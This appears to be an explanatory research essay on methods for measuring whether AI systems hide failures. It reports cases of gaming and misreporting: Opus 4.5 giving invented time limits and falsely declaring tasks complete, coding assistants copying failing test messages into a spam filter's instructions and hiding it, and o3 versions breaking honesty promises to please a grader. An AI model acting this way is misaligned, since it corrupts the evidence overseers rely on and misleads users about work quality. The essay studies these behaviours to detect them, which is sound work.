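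Two years later, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reported that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. In a follow-up survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Satisfaction had hardly changed, although accuracy had improved. However, the surveys covered different users, the 76% may not describe the version in the pilot, and users can be dissatisfied for other reasons, such as slow answers. The assessors were also strict, often marking an answer inaccurate because it covered only part of the question.

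These are separate totals, so they can't show whether the users who got inaccurate answers were satisfied. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reported that some early users were confident they would spot any mistakes, while others thought answers from GOV.UK couldn't be wrong. When the chatbot launched in May 2026, the tax expert Dan Neidle said it had given misleading answers about tax-free childcare and capital gains tax, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). A parent who didn't know the income limit for tax-free childcare would have had little chance of catching the childcare error.

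An audit should also ask users separately whether an answer was right and whether they liked it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, even though they rated the made-up answers less accurate than genuine ones. Satisfied users may therefore have noticed that something was wrong.

Researchers can also assess what people produce with an AI's help. Naveed and Fain had 198 people revise emails using feedback from one of four versions of an assistant. An AI grader then scored the final emails without knowing which version had helped. The scores did not differ significantly between versions, although users had found the accuracy-first version less satisfying. This method is inexpensive, but it relies on the grader recognising a good email.

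### Planting errors

Researchers can measure how many failures people notice by planting errors in some correct outputs and leaving others unchanged. The share of planted errors that people report estimates the detection rate, q, and the share of unchanged outputs that people complain about estimates the false alarm rate, f. Researchers need both rates to correct a complaint rate.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could catch errors planted in an AI system's judgements of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct judgements. They often recognised a problem without changing their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's judgement contained a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Judged by revisions alone, the experts would have seemed barely able to tell the planted errors from correct judgements.

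Planting errors takes little effort. If users report about 30% of failures, 200 planted errors are enough to estimate that share to within about six percentage points. But the experts in *EduPanel* knew they were supposed to check the AI's judgements. People using a chatbot at home have no such instruction and would probably catch fewer errors of similar difficulty. A realistic test would have to let people use the answers for something other than checking them and record whether they complained unprompted.

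Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones. If a researcher changes one figure in a correct report, the rest of the report may contradict it. But a model that gets the figure wrong itself may write the rest of the report to match. If training has taught the model to hide its failures, planted errors won't be hidden in the way researchers want to measure. Researchers can avoid this by showing new users real errors that experts have found.

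Researchers can't give a real patient the wrong dose to see whether the patient notices, so they have to use imaginary cases or correct the error before anyone acts on it. People may read less carefully when nothing is at stake, so tests with imaginary cases can underestimate how often people notice errors.

### Following up after weeks or months

Some failures show up only when someone acts on an answer. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas for language-model research. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. Each researcher was randomly assigned one idea within their preferred topics, without knowing its source, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. Experts had scored the written ideas in an earlier study, and a new group scored the finished projects, also without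 knowing the source of the ideas.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. The AI ideas started ahead and ended slightly behind, though the final difference wasn't significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Even experts overrated the AI's ideas when they had only the written proposals.

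We would expect this drop if training had taught the model to write impressive proposals, but a model that writes well and can't foresee practical problems would produce it too. Si and colleagues tested one model from 2024 and didn't compare it with a version from before reinforcement learning.

At the reported rates, the study's payments to researchers and reviewers come to about $120,000, excluding computing costs. Of the 66 people who began the work, 23 didn't finish, though only one stopped because of a problem with the idea itself.

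Researchers can also follow up with people who received personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in which 2,302 people in the UK discussed matters such as their health with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two weeks later, 75% of them said they had followed its advice, but the advice had not improved their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the share who said so was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

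This result doesn't show how much of the advice was bad. Some good advice, such as to retrain for another job, can't make anyone happier within two weeks. Helpful and harmful advice could also have cancelled out in the average. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to decide beforehand what each person's advice should achieve and by when.

A longer follow-up can at least correct a misleading first impression. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month. An AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than an AI that avoided one. The benefit shrank with repeated use, and the users' psychosocial health did not improve.

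### Comparing a model before and after training

Even a perfect count of failures can't show whether the cause is performativity or a capability shortfall, because both would produce more failures on work that training can't check. Researchers also need to know whether training made the failures harder to spot. They could test this with the design of Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, in which people judge answers that a model gave before and after reinforcement learning, using only questions it got wrong both times.

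This design needs paid evaluators and both versions of the model, and developers rarely release the earlier one. Researchers using it can also mistake growing skill for concealment. As programmers improve, their code may go from crashing at once to failing only on rare inputs, even if they aren't hiding anything. Researchers can check for this by training another copy of the model for just as long, but grading its answers against an answer key. If that copy's errors become equally hard to spot, rewarding answers for looking right probably isn't the cause.

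### Asking the model whether it finished

An easier test is to ask the model. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reports that when a model had stopped early and he asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered immediately that it hadn't. In another case, he had AIs write questions that were meant to require several steps of reasoning but gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

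Researchers could ask such questions after thousands of tasks where they already know what is missing.

A model that admits a flaw when asked may not have known about it before it checked. People similarly hand in essays with spelling mistakes they would find at once if asked to check. Greenblatt also doubts that Opus 4.5 has much insight into its own motives. When it told him it had been looking for an excuse to stop, he thought this was little better evidence than another AI's interpretation of the transcript.

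When a model's report omits a problem, the model may have failed to check for it, or may have found it and left it out. Researchers can distinguish these cases by having the model list any problems before it writes its report. If it had only failed to check, the report should now mention the problems it listed. If the list includes a serious flaw that the report omits, the model left it out despite having identified it.

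Some of Greenblatt's experience resembles this stricter test. When his AI reviewers told Opus 4.5 which parts of a task were missing, it sometimes replied with invented time limits instead of doing them. He also set up a program that let it stop only after it declared that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist, and it sometimes declared this falsely. The model was less honest when admitting the problem would have meant more work. However, a model near the limit of the text it can handle may simply lose track of what it has done.

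### Agents that alter tests of their own work

Models can also spoil the evidence people use to judge them. In 2026, a developer was improving a small AI program that sorts spam from ordinary messages. The program kept failing some of its tests, so the developer asked a coding assistant to add more varied examples to its instructions. The assistant copied the failing test messages into the instructions, and the program then passed many of those tests. When the developer objected, the assistant did it again in a way that was harder to spot.

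The developer then gave a similar task to four models, 20 times each. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a test message. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 runs and disclosed it in two, while Qwen3-coder did so in 15 and never disclosed it. After a complaint, Gemini copied test messages again in one of its 11 runs and Qwen in four of its 15. One reply described the copied messages as "genuinely new".

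A weak model may not understand why copying the test messages makes the score meaningless. Gemini disclosed the copying in some runs and in one of them presented it as a legitimate technique, which fits this explanation. Copying the messages again after a clear complaint is harder to excuse, but weak models also fail to follow clear instructions. This was one small task with 80 runs, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

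The developer proposed scoring such work twice, once with the test the model can see and once with a test it can't easily game. For the spam program, the second test could use new messages. A large drop would show that much of the apparent improvement was false. However, honest examples can also suit the old messages better than new ones, so researchers would need to know how far the score drops when nobody copies anything.

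The experiment also revealed a problem with asking models about their own work. The complaint about copied messages went to every model, including the two that hadn't copied any, and neither objected. Sonnet 5 had imitated the test messages closely enough to deserve some criticism, but GPT-5 replaced good examples. Researchers who ask models whether they finished a task should also ask about tasks the models did finish. If a model admits to missing work in 80% of incomplete tasks and also in 30% of complete ones, many of its admissions may just be agreement with the question.

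### Changing the model's beliefs about its grader

Researchers can also keep the task the same and change only what the model believes will earn a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

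Both copies then did coding tasks in which they had to break a promise of honesty to a supervisor in order to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each pair of copies started with the same skills and did the same tasks, so lack of ability can't easily explain the difference within a pair. The growth from early to late is harder to interpret, because the later version may just have been better at learning from the documents. Højmark and colleagues tested this with 14 sets of coding tasks, using documents about style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. When the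 documents set those other authorities against each other, its choices changed comparatively little. If the model had only become better at learning from documents, its choices should have changed in both cases.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the task itself, which would have taken much less compute than training each copy on about 20 million tokens of documents. But the model might not have treated the statement as true, or might have identified the task as a test. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should follow the user's preference because graders would reward this.

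These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results may not hold for the model OpenAI released. The results also cover a narrow set of tasks, mostly in coding. And pleasing a grader isn't always the same as looking successful, because a grader that checks answers well rewards good work.

The test can also miss performativity. A model may have learned to leave out bad news because this once earned rewards, without knowing what a grader is. Changing its beliefs about graders wouldn't affect that habit. Greenblatt suspects that much of what he saw came from habits like this, which persisted after he told the model to stop.

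### A study that varies both properties

A single study could independently vary what the grader can check and what the user can notice. For example, a model could be asked to analyse a shop chain's sales records and report which branch is losing the most regular customers. The researchers would generate the records themselves, so they would know every answer.

They train three copies of the same small model on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts:

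| Copy | How the grader scores a report |
|---|---|
| Answer key | It compares the branch named in the report with the right one |
| Random errors | It uses the answer key but reverses 30% of its marks at random |
| Appearance | It predicts whether a hurried manager would approve the report, without access to the records or the answer |

The second copy is needed because the appearance grader also gives the model less information about which answers are right, so the model may learn less. If the appearance grader marks 70% of reports correctly, a grader with 30% random errors is about as unreliable overall, but its mistakes don't favour convincing reports. The researchers would have to keep checking that the two graders' error rates match during training, because the appearance grader may get worse as the model learns to get high marks from it.

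Each report goes to two people playing the chain's manager. One of them, picked at random, also gets a simple chart of regular customers at each branch, which makes a wrong answer easy to spot. This happens after training, so it can't change what the models write.

The answer key gives the true failure rate. Experts who don't know which copy wrote a report compare it with the model's work log, looking for guesses presented as findings and steps left out without explanation. The managers' complaints about wrong and right reports give q and f. The researchers also ask each copy whether its report has any problems, even when it has none.

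| Outcome | If performativity is the cause | If a capability shortfall is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | The appearance copy fails more than the random-error copy | Those two fail about equally often, and more than the answer-key copy |
| Failed reports that hide a problem | Most common in the appearance copy | About equally common in all three |
| Errors caught without the chart | Fewest in the appearance copy's reports | About the same share for all three |
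| Errors caught with the chart | Most errors, whichever copy made them | Most errors, whichever copy made them |
| Problems admitted only when asked | Most common in the appearance copy | About equally common in all three |

To compare the copies at equal correctness, the researchers use reports on tasks that all three got wrong. If the share of errors caught fell from 50% to 35%, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting the drop with 200 such reports from each copy. With 100 correct reports per copy also included to measure false alarms, the study needs 1,800 judgements, or 180 people judging ten reports each. In practice it would need somewhat more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The researchers should also train several copies with each grader, because the results of reinforcement learning can vary between runs.

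Both explanations could be partly right. Suppose the answer-key copy fails 20% of the time, the random-error copy 30% and the appearance copy 35%. Of the 15-point difference between the answer-key and appearance copies, ten points would then come from less reliable feedback and five from rewarding reports for looking right. If the appearance copy also hid more problems, those five points would be good evidence of performativity. These proportions would apply only to this small model and this task, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with its own graders to find them for a commercial model.
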